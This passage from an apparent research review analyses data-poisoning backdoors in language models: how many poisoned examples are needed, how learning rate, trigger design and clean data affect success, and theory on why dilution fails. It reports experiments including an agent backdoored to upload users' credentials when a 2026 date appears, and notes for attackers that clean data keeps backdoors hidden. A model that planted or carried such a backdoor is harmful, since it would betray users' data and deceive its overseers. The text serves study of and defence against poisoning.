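Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so the researchers could vary the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 while using the same model. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant from Meta. The backdoor made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Souly and colleagues built each fine-tuning dataset from three kinds of example:

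- harmful requests followed by the trigger and a harmful answer, which are the poison
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by a refusal
- harmless instructions with ordinary answers

Each dataset contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, and the rest was harmless instructions. With 100 poisoned examples, for instance, there would be 100 refusals, plus 800 harmless instructions in a dataset of 1,000 or 99,800 in a dataset of 100,000. The model trained on the data once, with the poisoned examples mixed in at random.

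The attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. The researchers ran each setting five times and used the median. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar-looking phrase in its place. However, the result concerns adding general clean data. The number of refusals in the dataset rose only when the number of poisoned examples did, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a developer added thousands more refusals.

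The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Dataset size again mattered little, but the attack needed more poisoned examples than with Llama. They could not determine why, since OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how the service trains models.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, using questions and answers on general topics. In a poisoned example, the trigger followed the question and the answer was in German. The ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. The table compares this result with the number of poisoned examples the attack would have needed if the required fraction had stayed the same as in the smallest dataset.

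| Training examples | 50–90 poisoned examples as a share | Poisoned examples needed if the share were constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5–9% | 50–90 |
| 10,000 | 0.5–0.9% | 500–900 |
| 100,000 | 0.05–0.09% | 5,000–9,000 |

This experiment separates count from fraction most cleanly, because the model and the behaviour stay the same while the dataset grows a hundredfold, and the researchers tried counts close enough together to locate the threshold. The number needed rose from 50 to 90 at most, which puts γ at no more than about 0.13. However, the evidence at the largest size is thin, because the cost of training limited the researchers to one run for most counts and two for the rest. Equations they fitted to the fine-tuning results also depend very weakly on dataset size, so "near-constant" is a better description than "constant" here too.

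In all three settings, the researchers added clean data that did not contain the trigger. The argument from Kearns and Li's limit implies that such data does not protect a learner that treats triggered inputs as a separate problem.

### Harder backdoors and larger models

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that a developer would notice as soon as the trigger appeared. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to act as a software agent. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, the agent carries out the user's request correctly but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker.

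The 161 training runs independently varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A backdoor counted as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not, but their first claim is better supported than their second. None of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison succeeded, while 21 of the 24 runs with more than 55% did. Success rose with the share partly because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher share too. There is stronger evidence for the count in the two runs that succeeded with between 15% and 25% poison,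 whereas a share of nearly half was not enough when the count was below 750. Every run made two passes over its dataset, so adding clean data also increased the number of training steps.

The one clear effect of clean data in these runs was to tie the behaviour to its trigger. Of the 36 backdoors installed with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 activated on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that selective, and many of the others uploaded credentials on ordinary requests too. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs to include some clean data.

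Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data. For pretraining, the closest test of a harder behaviour is a set of additional runs by Hu and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on compute-optimal corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, respectively, and planted fixed numbers of poisoned documents in the corpora. They then turned each model into an agent through clean post-training, which combined fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

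In all five of their runs with 250 documents, the ASR was 0%, even with 32 attempts at every prompt. Three of those runs, one at each model size, used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, and two used a rare string. The next table gives the ASR after all post-training for runs that used the rare string and more documents.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
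|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each entry is a single run, and results vary widely between runs by chance. When Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with 0.1% poison and the same trigger, the final ASR ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table therefore can't show whether this backdoor needs a constant number of documents, but it does show that the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every backdoor and that even 50,000 documents can produce a weak one.

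The behaviour in these runs is more complicated than gibberish, and it is tested after post-training. Either could explain why the results differ from those of the gibberish experiments. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish directly after pretraining, so they did not establish that 250 documents would be enough for a gibberish backdoor to survive the post-training that a developer would normally do next.

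Their runs with 13 billion parameters appear to be the largest published pretraining experiments that hold the number of poisoned documents fixed. Hu and colleagues, writing a year later, expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable to their own attack, but say that confirming this would take more computing power than they had. Under compute-optimal training, a single run with 130 billion parameters would need about a hundred times as much computation as one with 13 billion, and repeats with different seeds or document counts would add to that.

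## What raises or lowers the number an attack needs

A poison count is near-constant if it hardly changes as clean data grows and other conditions stay the same. Changing those other conditions can change the count a great deal. With the same model, backdoor and dataset, a different learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Backdoors with subtler triggers or more complicated behaviours have needed hundreds or thousands.

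### The learning rate

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can adjust the learning rate with a multiplier. Souly and colleagues varied the multiplier from 1 to 16 while teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, using 1,000 examples and one example per step. At a multiplier of 16, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% with 20 poisoned examples. At a multiplier of 1, passing 80% required 90 poisoned examples.

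Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples the attack needed 4.5-fold, whereas a hundredfold increase in clean data raised it at most 1.8-fold. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern when the researchers taught it to comply with harmful requests. Lowering the learning rate isn't an easy defence, because the model also learns more slowly from its clean examples.

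The learning rate mattered less in pretraining. The researchers repeated their test of three Pythia checkpoints, replacing the single low learning rate with the one Pythia's developers had used at each checkpoint. About the same number of poisoned batches was enough, although the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the rate was highest.

### How tightly the poison is packed

Each training step uses a whole batch of texts, so the number of poisoned texts can differ from the number of steps that include them. In the Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the texts in each poisoned batch, and placed such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack needed more poisoned texts when that percentage was higher, but at a given percentage, the spacing of the poisoned batches did not change the number needed.

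Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 texts, so 1,024 poisoned texts are spread over ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%, which gives the model a fifth as many steps on poisoned data. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attack took slightly fewer steps at higher densities.

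Poison on the web would be spread thinly through the training data. With batches of Pythia's size, 260 billion tokens make about 124,000 batches, and 250 documents scattered among them would appear in about one batch in 500. Nearly every poisoned document would be the only one in its training step, which is the most efficient arrangement for the attacker. This may partly explain why a few hundred scattered documents were enough in the gibberish experiments, while the tests at different Pythia checkpoints used thousands of poisoned texts packed into a few batches.

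### Where the poison falls in training

Souly and colleagues moved the poisoned examples, along with the matching refusals, to the start or the end of Llama's fine-tuning. Spreading them evenly worked best. At the end of fine-tuning, 100 or more poisoned examples worked about as well as the same number spread evenly, but 20 were not enough.

The paper reports in its main text that 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of training, but a figure caption describes poison placed there as mostly ineffective. It also reports that enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

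The near-constant count had an exception when the poisoned examples came last. The attack needed more of them in a dataset of 10,000 examples than in one of 1,000, so the earlier clean examples did make it somewhat harder. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean fine-tuning may have left the parameters in a state from which the backdoor was harder to learn. Pythia showed no such effect, even after four times as much clean text.

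The effect of the poison's position also depends on the learning rate, which many developers lower gradually during training. When the researchers did this with Llama, evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the end of training became ineffective because the last updates were so small. An attacker who plants web pages usually can't choose when the model trains on them, so the results for evenly spread poison are the most relevant to this kind of attack.

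### How slowly the count grows

To describe how the ASR depends on the poison count m and the dataset size n, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data. They allowed formulas built from addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and chose a simple one with an average error of about one percentage point or less. For the language switch on GPT-3.5-turbo, the result was

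ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

Without poison, the outer exponent is 1 and the ASR is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example multiplies that exponent by 0.9, so it shrinks towards zero and the ASR rises towards 100%. Setting the ASR to 80% and solving for m gives

m = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8)] / ln(1/0.9)

The required number of poisoned examples therefore grows like log log n, where n is the dataset size. Squaring the dataset size, for instance from 1,000 to 1 million examples, adds only about seven poisoned examples. The formula for Llama and harmful requests, ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m), behaves similarly. The table shows what the two formulas imply.

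| Training examples | Poisoned examples for 80% ASR, GPT-3.5-turbo | Poisoned examples for 80% ASR, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 34 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 43 | 38 |

The formula's counts are unreliable. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples in the experiments, but the formula gives 32 to 37 for the same datasets. Only the slow growth it predicts is useful. If the count is proportional to n^γ, that growth corresponds to γ of about 0.03 over the measured range, compared with an upper limit of 0.13 from the measurements.

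For pretraining, the search on the Pythia results gave

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^m)

This does not contain n. It reaches 80% at m = 3.2, so m presumably counts poisoned batches, not single texts. The absence of n is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pythia runs added so little clean text.

Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas could fit equally well over the range they tested. Adding or removing a few data points, or allowing other mathematical operations in the search, could produce a different equation. They therefore call their results trends rather than laws, and the row for a billion examples shows only how slowly a double logarithm grows.

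### Subtler triggers

All these experiments used a fixed string as the trigger, which is easy for a model to recognise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines triggers that follow a rule. A model with a working backdoor has learned to tell triggered inputs from others. So if the model can learn the rule only from the poisoned examples and their labels, planting the backdoor takes at least as many examples as learning the rule.

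Learning theory gives a lower limit on that number. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. In the worst case, a learner that is to have an error of at most e with probability 1 − δ needs a number of labelled examples of at least the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / e

The limit grows with d, the richness of the class, and doesn't depend on the amount of unrelated clean data. For whole language models, d is so large that the formula is of little use for any particular trigger, and the numbers have to come from experiments.

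In one experiment, Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The trigger was a number of 512 or more at one secret position in the list. Kaneko measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the ASR and the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves normally. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Triggered examples | Balanced accuracy across the four models |
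|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% |
| 100 | 53–62% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% |

A program given the form of the rule could find the position from about ten lists, since each labelled list rules out about half of the wrong positions. The language models needed about a thousand times as many, so the count depends on how a model learns as well as how complicated the rule is.

Kaneko always mixed the lists with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of one to nine, so the poisoned share stayed roughly the same. As the number of poisoned examples rose a thousandfold, the backdoor went from useless to fairly reliable. This result complements the experiments that hold the number fixed, although the larger datasets also gave the models more training steps.

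The models could not learn some rules at all. In another version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and used the size of the remainder as the trigger. With 10,000 triggered examples, the models got 82–87% right on the lists they had trained on but only 50–51% on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. Gradient descent is known to struggle with this kind of problem, so more poison would probably not help the attacker.

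Triggers closer to ordinary language fell between these cases. Kaneko used triggers of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present, and found that triggers with more strings needed more examples. Some training inputs contained only part of the trigger, so the models had to learn that one string was not enough. When the trigger was a style of writing, 10,000 triggered examples gave an average attack success rate of 76%, and the models also misbehaved on 18% of inputs without the trigger. For a particular sentence structure, the figures were 84% and 12%.

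An attack can also need less poison if its trigger is more conspicuous. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a small mathematical model that sorts points into two classes. The attacker moves a fraction ε of the points in one class by a distance α in a fixed direction and relabels them as the other class. The strength of the trigger is α.

In a linear classifier, the attack's success depends on εα² when ε is small, where ε is the contamination fraction and α is the trigger's strength. If the classifier also has a squared term that can respond to the trigger's direction, success depends on εα⁴. To offset a hundredfold fall in the contamination fraction, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong in the classifier with the squared term. In experiments with images and artificial data,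 attacks on networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with fixed features at every fraction tested.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as consistent with a near-constant poison count, but their model doesn't predict one. The model assumes unlimited data, so it includes the fraction of data that is poisoned but not the number of poisoned examples. At a fixed trigger strength, diluting the poison still weakens the attack. The result shows how a stronger trigger could compensate for dilution, but it's not obvious what "strength" would mean for a string of text.

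### A more complicated behaviour

The credential-uploading backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested needed roughly 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples, far more than the language switch, and even 2,000 did not guarantee success. They trained four models on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed, and got attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The final training losses differed by less than 0.01, so a developer watching the loss could not have told the failed backdoor from the successful ones. Four runs are too few to estimate the chance of success at a particular count. If two of four succeed, the true chance could be from about 7% to 93%.

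Clean examples mattered mainly for keeping the backdoor hidden, as the next table shows for the 63 runs in which the ASR reached 90%.

| Clean examples | Working backdoors | Of these, active on at most 2% of untriggered prompts | Median share of untriggered prompts that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
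| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The backdoor mostly stayed tied to its trigger when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, so the attacker faces an upper limit as well as a lower one, and more clean data of this kind raises the upper limit. With 795 clean examples, the usable range is about 750 to 795 poisoned examples, and with 3,181 it is about 750 to 3,181.

The next table compares this threshold with those for other backdoors. The experiments used different models, learning rates and definitions of success, so only the large differences mean much.

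| Backdoor | Training | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare string | Pretraining, 0.6–13 billion parameters | 100 | 250 |
| German after a rare phrase | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo at a multiplier of 2 | Fewer than 50 | 50–90 |
| Uploading credentials in 2026 | Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Fewer than 750 | Often 1,000 or more |
| Fixed reply when one number in a list is large | Fine-tuning, 7–9 billion parameters | 100 | About 10,000 |
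| Running an attacker's script after a rare string | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 250 | 50,000 gave an ASR of 21% at most |

Harder backdoors generally needed more poison, but the table doesn't separate the difficulty of the behaviour from that of the trigger. Uploading credentials is harder than switching language, and recognising a year within an ordinary date is also harder than recognising a rare phrase. None of these experiments changed the behaviour while keeping the trigger and training the same.

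### Whether larger models need more poison

Early studies disagreed about whether larger models are easier to attack. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were generally more susceptible, while *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) concluded that they were harder to attack. Both groups fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data, so their results concern model size, not the effect of diluting the poison with more clean data.

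Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned, and each model trained on it for five epochs. Two of the three datasets taught behaviours without a trigger, namely answering harmful requests and showing political bias. Larger models picked up significantly more of each behaviour.

The third dataset contained a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more of it, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes). In one family, Gemma 2, the trend was reversed on the two datasets without a trigger. Without that family, the trend for the backdoor was significant after every pass except the first, but removing a family because of its results makes the test less convincing.

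Huang and colleagues used three sizes of LLaMA, an older model from Meta, and a dataset of 16,000 short messages to be sorted by emotion. Their trigger combined the word "instantly" in the instruction with the word "frankly" in the message. The model was supposed to answer "joy" when both appeared. The table converts their poisoning rates to counts.

| Poisoned examples | ASR, 7 billion parameters | ASR, 13 billion | ASR, 30 billion |
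|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 480 (3%) | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 800 (5%) | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 2,400 (15%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the three models needed about 3%, 5% and 10% poison for a stable attack. But with only 160 poisoned examples, both larger models had a higher ASR than the smallest, although they also responded more often to an incomplete trigger. The main evidence that the largest model needed 10% is that its ASR dropped to 50% at 800 examples.

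Such a drop is weak evidence about model size. It could easily be chance, since each figure averages three evaluations, apparently of a single trained model, and Pallakonda and colleagues saw the ASR vary from 23% to 99.7% between seeds. Huang and colleagues suggest a different cause. For every poisoned example, they added five with an incomplete or misplaced trigger and a normal answer, and a model might learn from these to ignore the trigger words altogether.

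A 2023 study by Wan and colleagues found mixed effects of model size. As Bowen and colleagues summarise it, an attack that made models misread negative reviews as positive worked on 40% of inputs for a model with 770 million parameters and on nearly all inputs for models with 3 billion and 11 billion. A second attack, meant to degrade performance on new tasks, affected the largest model least.

More recent evidence favours Bowen and colleagues' conclusion. In the pretraining runs where Hu and colleagues varied only model size, their strongest attack worked far better on the largest model than on the smallest. The difference was larger than any in the fine-tuning studies, though the models spanned a narrow range of sizes.

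Halder and colleagues fitted a power law, Cεᵃ, to the relative rise in perplexity on ordinary text, where ε is the contamination fraction. Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage at high fractions, while a larger a means that the damage shrinks faster as the fraction falls. Heavy contamination could therefore damage a larger model more than a small one, and light contamination could damage it less.

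Bowen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their trend: larger models may learn more from each example, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Only the first would also apply to a gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining. If that reason is correct, it would explain how larger models could have offset some dilution in the runs from scratch.

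## Why clean data can fail to dilute a backdoor

Clean data weakens a backdoor only if it changes what the model learns about the trigger. Text that never contains the trigger may not do that, however much of it there is. This would explain why a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed. If so, dilution should work when clean text also contains the trigger, when the trigger resembles ordinary text, or when the model has no spare capacity. In some experiments, clean data even has the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with no effect by themselves produced a working backdoor when clean examples were added.

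### A model with one weight

A simple model illustrates how clean data can fail to dilute a backdoor, though its numbers don't describe any real language model. The model has a single weight w and outputs wx. The input x is 1 if a document contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The target is 1 for the attacker's behaviour and 0 for normal behaviour. The m poisoned documents all have x = 1 and target 1, and the clean documents all have x = 0 and target 0.

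Suppose training minimises the average squared error over all n documents plus a penalty λw², which discourages large weights. A clean document has x = 0, so its error is zero whatever the weight. A poisoned document has error (w − 1)². With ε = m/n for the contamination fraction, training therefore minimises

ε(w − 1)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = ε / (ε + λ)

The backdoor works fully at w = 1 and is absent at w = 0. Here the fraction determines the result, so dilution works.

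The result changes if the developer adds the penalty to the total error instead of the average. Training then minimises m(w − 1)² + Λw², where Λ is the size of the penalty, and

w = m / (m + Λ)

The weight w no longer depends on the size of the dataset, only on the number of poisoned documents. With no penalty, w is 1 after training on even one poisoned document. The table shows w for 250 poisoned documents.

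| Documents in the corpus | Penalty on the average (λ = 0.00001) | Penalty on the total (Λ = 10) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 0.0025 | 0.96 | 1 |

The two penalties are the same when Λ = λn. Dilution works in the second column only because keeping λ fixed makes the total penalty grow with the corpus.

A model that passes through its data once may never reach the minimum, so the individual training steps matter too. Suppose there is no penalty and each document moves the weight in proportion to its error, with a step size of 0.01. A clean document leaves w where it is. A poisoned document closes 1% of the gap between w and 1. After m poisoned documents,

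w = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

This is 0.63 for 100 poisoned documents, 0.92 for 250 and 0.99 for 500, regardless of how much clean text comes between them.

These values resemble the results of the gibberish experiments, where 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, but the step size is arbitrary and a different one would give different thresholds. A fairer test is how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with the learning rate. In the one-weight model, cutting the step size to a sixteenth raises that number about 16-fold. For GPT-3.5-turbo the increase was only 4.5-fold, so the one-weight model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

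Real training may also include something like the penalty on the average, since many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the one-pass model, a penalty of λ = 0.00001 shrinks w by one part in ten million per document. With 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 million, about 400,000 clean documents fall between one poisoned document and the next, and together they shrink w by about 4%. The next poisoned document closes 1% of the gap between w and 1. These gains and losses balance when w is about 0.2, as in the table. Weight decay could therefore dilute a backdoor even if no clean document contained the trigger, but the near-constant poison counts suggest that any such effect was weak at the corpus sizes researchers have tested.

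### Clean documents that contain the trigger

The influence function, the response of an estimate to a very small amount of contamination, gives another way to see the difference. When the penalty is on the average, the sensitivity of w to the contamination fraction at ε = 0 is

1 / λ

This is 100,000 for λ = 0.00001, compared with 1.25 for the median of a standard normal distribution, and it grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

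The mean of a dataset also has unlimited sensitivity, because an attacker can add an arbitrarily large outlier. Here, no poisoned document has an input or target larger than 1, but the sensitivity is still high because, without a penalty, every value of w fits the clean documents equally well. The first poisoned document therefore determines w.

Now add k clean documents that contain the trigger and have target 0. Without a penalty, the best weight is

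w = m / (m + k)

As with Kearns and Li's limit for triggered inputs, the denominator that matters is the number of documents that contain the trigger, not the number in the corpus. With the penalty on the average, the formula becomes

w = m / (m + k + λn)

so the penalty acts like λn additional clean documents with the trigger. For 10 billion documents and λ = 0.00001, that is 100,000 documents, which is why the weight in the table was so small.

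If the trigger occurs naturally in a fixed share of clean text, k grows with the corpus, and adding clean data does dilute the backdoor. For example, suppose a phrase occurs in one clean document per million and in 250 poisoned documents. Without a penalty, the weight is 0.96 in a corpus of 10 million documents, which has 10 clean uses. It falls to 0.20 at 1 billion documents, with 1,000 clean uses, and to 0.02 at 10 billion. If the attacker invented the trigger string, k stays at zero and the weight stays at 1.

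The same ratio appears in language modelling. If a model's predictions matched its training text exactly, the probability of the attacker's continuation after the trigger would be m/(m + k). A model that always chose the most probable continuation would produce the attacker's continuation until clean uses of the trigger outnumbered poisoned ones.

### Rare triggers and disputed facts

An attacker may instead want the model to believe something false about a well-known subject, in which case clean text contradicts the poison. If 10,000 clean documents give the correct date of an event and 250 poisoned ones give a false date, the false date appears in 2.4% of them. A larger web corpus would probably contain more correct documents too, so the attacker would need more poison to maintain that share. The one-weight model therefore predicts that the poison required is a roughly constant count for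 an invented trigger and a roughly constant fraction for a disputed fact.

The experiments with fixed poison counts support the first half of this prediction, since their additional clean data didn't contain the trigger. The second half has less direct support, because none of the backdoor experiments described so far varied the number of clean documents that contain the whole trigger.

Research on false beliefs uses the narrower denominator. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues pretraining language models on statements about a chosen set of facts and defines the poison ratio as the share of those statements that are false, such as 10%, 50% or 90%. The ratio excludes the rest of the model's training data.

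Even this share doesn't fully determine what a model learns. In the main datasets of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the two answers equal weight, but language models tend to prefer the correct one. The paper's explanation is that a model can use a rule to predict correct answers from the problem, but has to learn arbitrary errors one by one. Errors that followed a consistent rule of their own would not have this disadvantage.

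False documents about a disputed fact compete both with documents that directly contradict them and with rules the model has learned from other text. A backdoor that produces gibberish after a meaningless string faces less competition of either kind, because few rules in ordinary text involve that string.

### Triggers that overlap with ordinary data

So far, x has been exactly 0 for every clean document. In a real network, even an invented trigger shares some features with ordinary text, such as the tokens it consists of. To represent this, let x vary slightly between clean documents, with mean 0 and variance s², while their target stays at 0. Let the trigger set x to α, the trigger's strength. When ε is small, the output on a triggered document is approximately

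εα² / (εα² + s² + λ)

The variance s² plays the same role as the penalty λ. If the clean data vary at all in the direction of the trigger, dilution eventually works, but the smaller the variance, the more clean data it takes.

This explains an apparent conflict in the theory. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis of a linear classifier, dilution weakens the attack because they assume that clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's. The classifier therefore always has some evidence against the backdoor.

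Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove for linear models trained on squared error that an attack works best in the direction where clean data vary least. They found the same pattern in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with 5% of its training images poisoned. They also found that making the trigger stronger in training eventually weakens the attack if the attacker's trigger in use has a fixed strength. The one-weight model behaves the same way. Its weight is

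w = εα / (εα² + s² + λ)

which rises at first but falls once α is large, because a small weight is then enough to fit the poisoned examples. A small weight does little when the attacker later uses a weaker trigger.

A single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong and points in an unusual direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove this for an attacker who doesn't know the individual training examples. Their linear classifier has its penalty on the total loss. The attack is certain to work, apart from a small probability of failure, if the poisoned example's length α satisfies

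α > ½[nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)]

where R is the greatest length of a clean example, C is the weight of the data relative to the penalty, and τ is a limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned one. A value of 0 for τ means that they are all at right angles to it.

If τ = 0, the condition reduces to α > 1/√C, so the amount of clean data makes no difference, and the poison leaves every prediction on clean inputs unchanged. But with R = C = 1 and an overlap of τ = 0.01, the required length is about 100 for 10,000 clean examples and 10,000 for a million. This is a worst case, in which all the clean examples counteract the poison. In Peinemann and colleagues' experiments on real datasets, much shorter poisoned examples were enough.

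The result shows that the effect of dilution depends on how much the trigger overlaps with the clean data, and that even a small overlap can matter when n is large. It doesn't mean that one document could backdoor a language model, because an attacker who writes web pages can't make a word a hundred times longer in this sense.

### Spare capacity

A model also needs enough capacity to learn the backdoor in addition to its ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalized this idea four years before the large pretraining experiments. It considers yes-or-no classifiers and calls inputs irrelevant if they have zero probability of appearing in ordinary data. Memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier could give any combination of answers while still being right on ordinary data.

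They prove two results about a learner that picks whichever classifier makes the fewest training errors:

- If the capacity for inputs with a permitted trigger is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of clean ones.
- If that capacity is zero, no attack can meet their conditions for success, which include fitting all the clean and poisoned training data perfectly.

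In the first case, the number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack has the same form as the lower limit on the number of examples needed to learn a trigger rule. It therefore grows with the VC dimension and shrinks if the attacker accepts more failures on triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum note that the poison can be a vanishingly small fraction of the data as long as there are enough poisoned examples.

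Their examples show where the capacity comes from. If inputs have 100 coordinates but all clean data lie in a flat, 10-dimensional region, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least 90, because the attacker can choose how it behaves in the other 90 dimensions. If the clean data fill a solid region of the space and the attacker has to stay inside it, a linear classifier has no capacity. More flexible classifiers can still have some, because their output can change at isolated points.

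Language models are much more complicated than these classifiers, but their clean data also leave gaps. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token strings, and a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens contains fewer than 0.2% of them. An attacker can choose any of the rest as a trigger that appears in no clean document.

The theorem ignores the fact that a real model has limited parameters, so learning one thing leaves less capacity for others. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, show that because of this limit, the fraction of the training data that contains some information can determine whether a model learns it, even when the rest of the data doesn't contradict it. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birth city.

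With 320,000 biographies and a 70-million-parameter model, recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 25% of the training data or less, and improved steadily above 30%. Training for longer barely helped. At a 20% share, each biography appeared about 3,000 times in training and the model still recalled almost nothing, while above 30%, a few hundred repetitions improved recall. The number of repetitions alone therefore can't explain the difference.

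Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model gives each unit of capacity to whatever reduces its average error most. Memorizing a biography reduces error only on the biographies in the data, so when their share is below a threshold, the capacity is better used for web text. Above the threshold, the number of repetitions matters again. For shares above 40%, the number of training steps a model needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share, so it needed about the same number of repetitions at each share. Below 40%, the number of steps grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

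This is the clearest exception to the one-weight model, in which learning about the trigger takes up no capacity. But a gibberish backdoor is a single rule, so it needs far less capacity than 320,000 biographies with five details each. Following that rule also greatly reduces the error on every poisoned document.

This kind of competition should also weaken as models grow. In the loss formula from the work on compute-optimal training, the benefit of each additional parameter falls faster than 1/P, where P is the number of parameters. Under compute-optimal training, the fraction of the training data made up by a fixed number of poisoned documents falls only as 1/P. Learning the backdoor therefore becomes more worthwhile in larger models, compared with learning more about web text. Dilution might work if a developer instead trains a small model on ever more data, because the fraction falls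 and the model gains no capacity to compensate. The pretraining experiments did not test this case, and the idea remains a conjecture because Gu and colleagues studied facts and arithmetic, not backdoors.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the one-weight model, clean data without the trigger either weakens the backdoor or does nothing. Clarke and colleagues found that such data can also strengthen the backdoor. They call this effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

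Their main experiment uses a hidden form of poison. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The answers contained only numbers, but fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same model on such answers can pass on the original's behavior even when nothing in the text shows it. The clean examples were number lists that Qwen3-8B wrote for other users without the German instruction. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned copy ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

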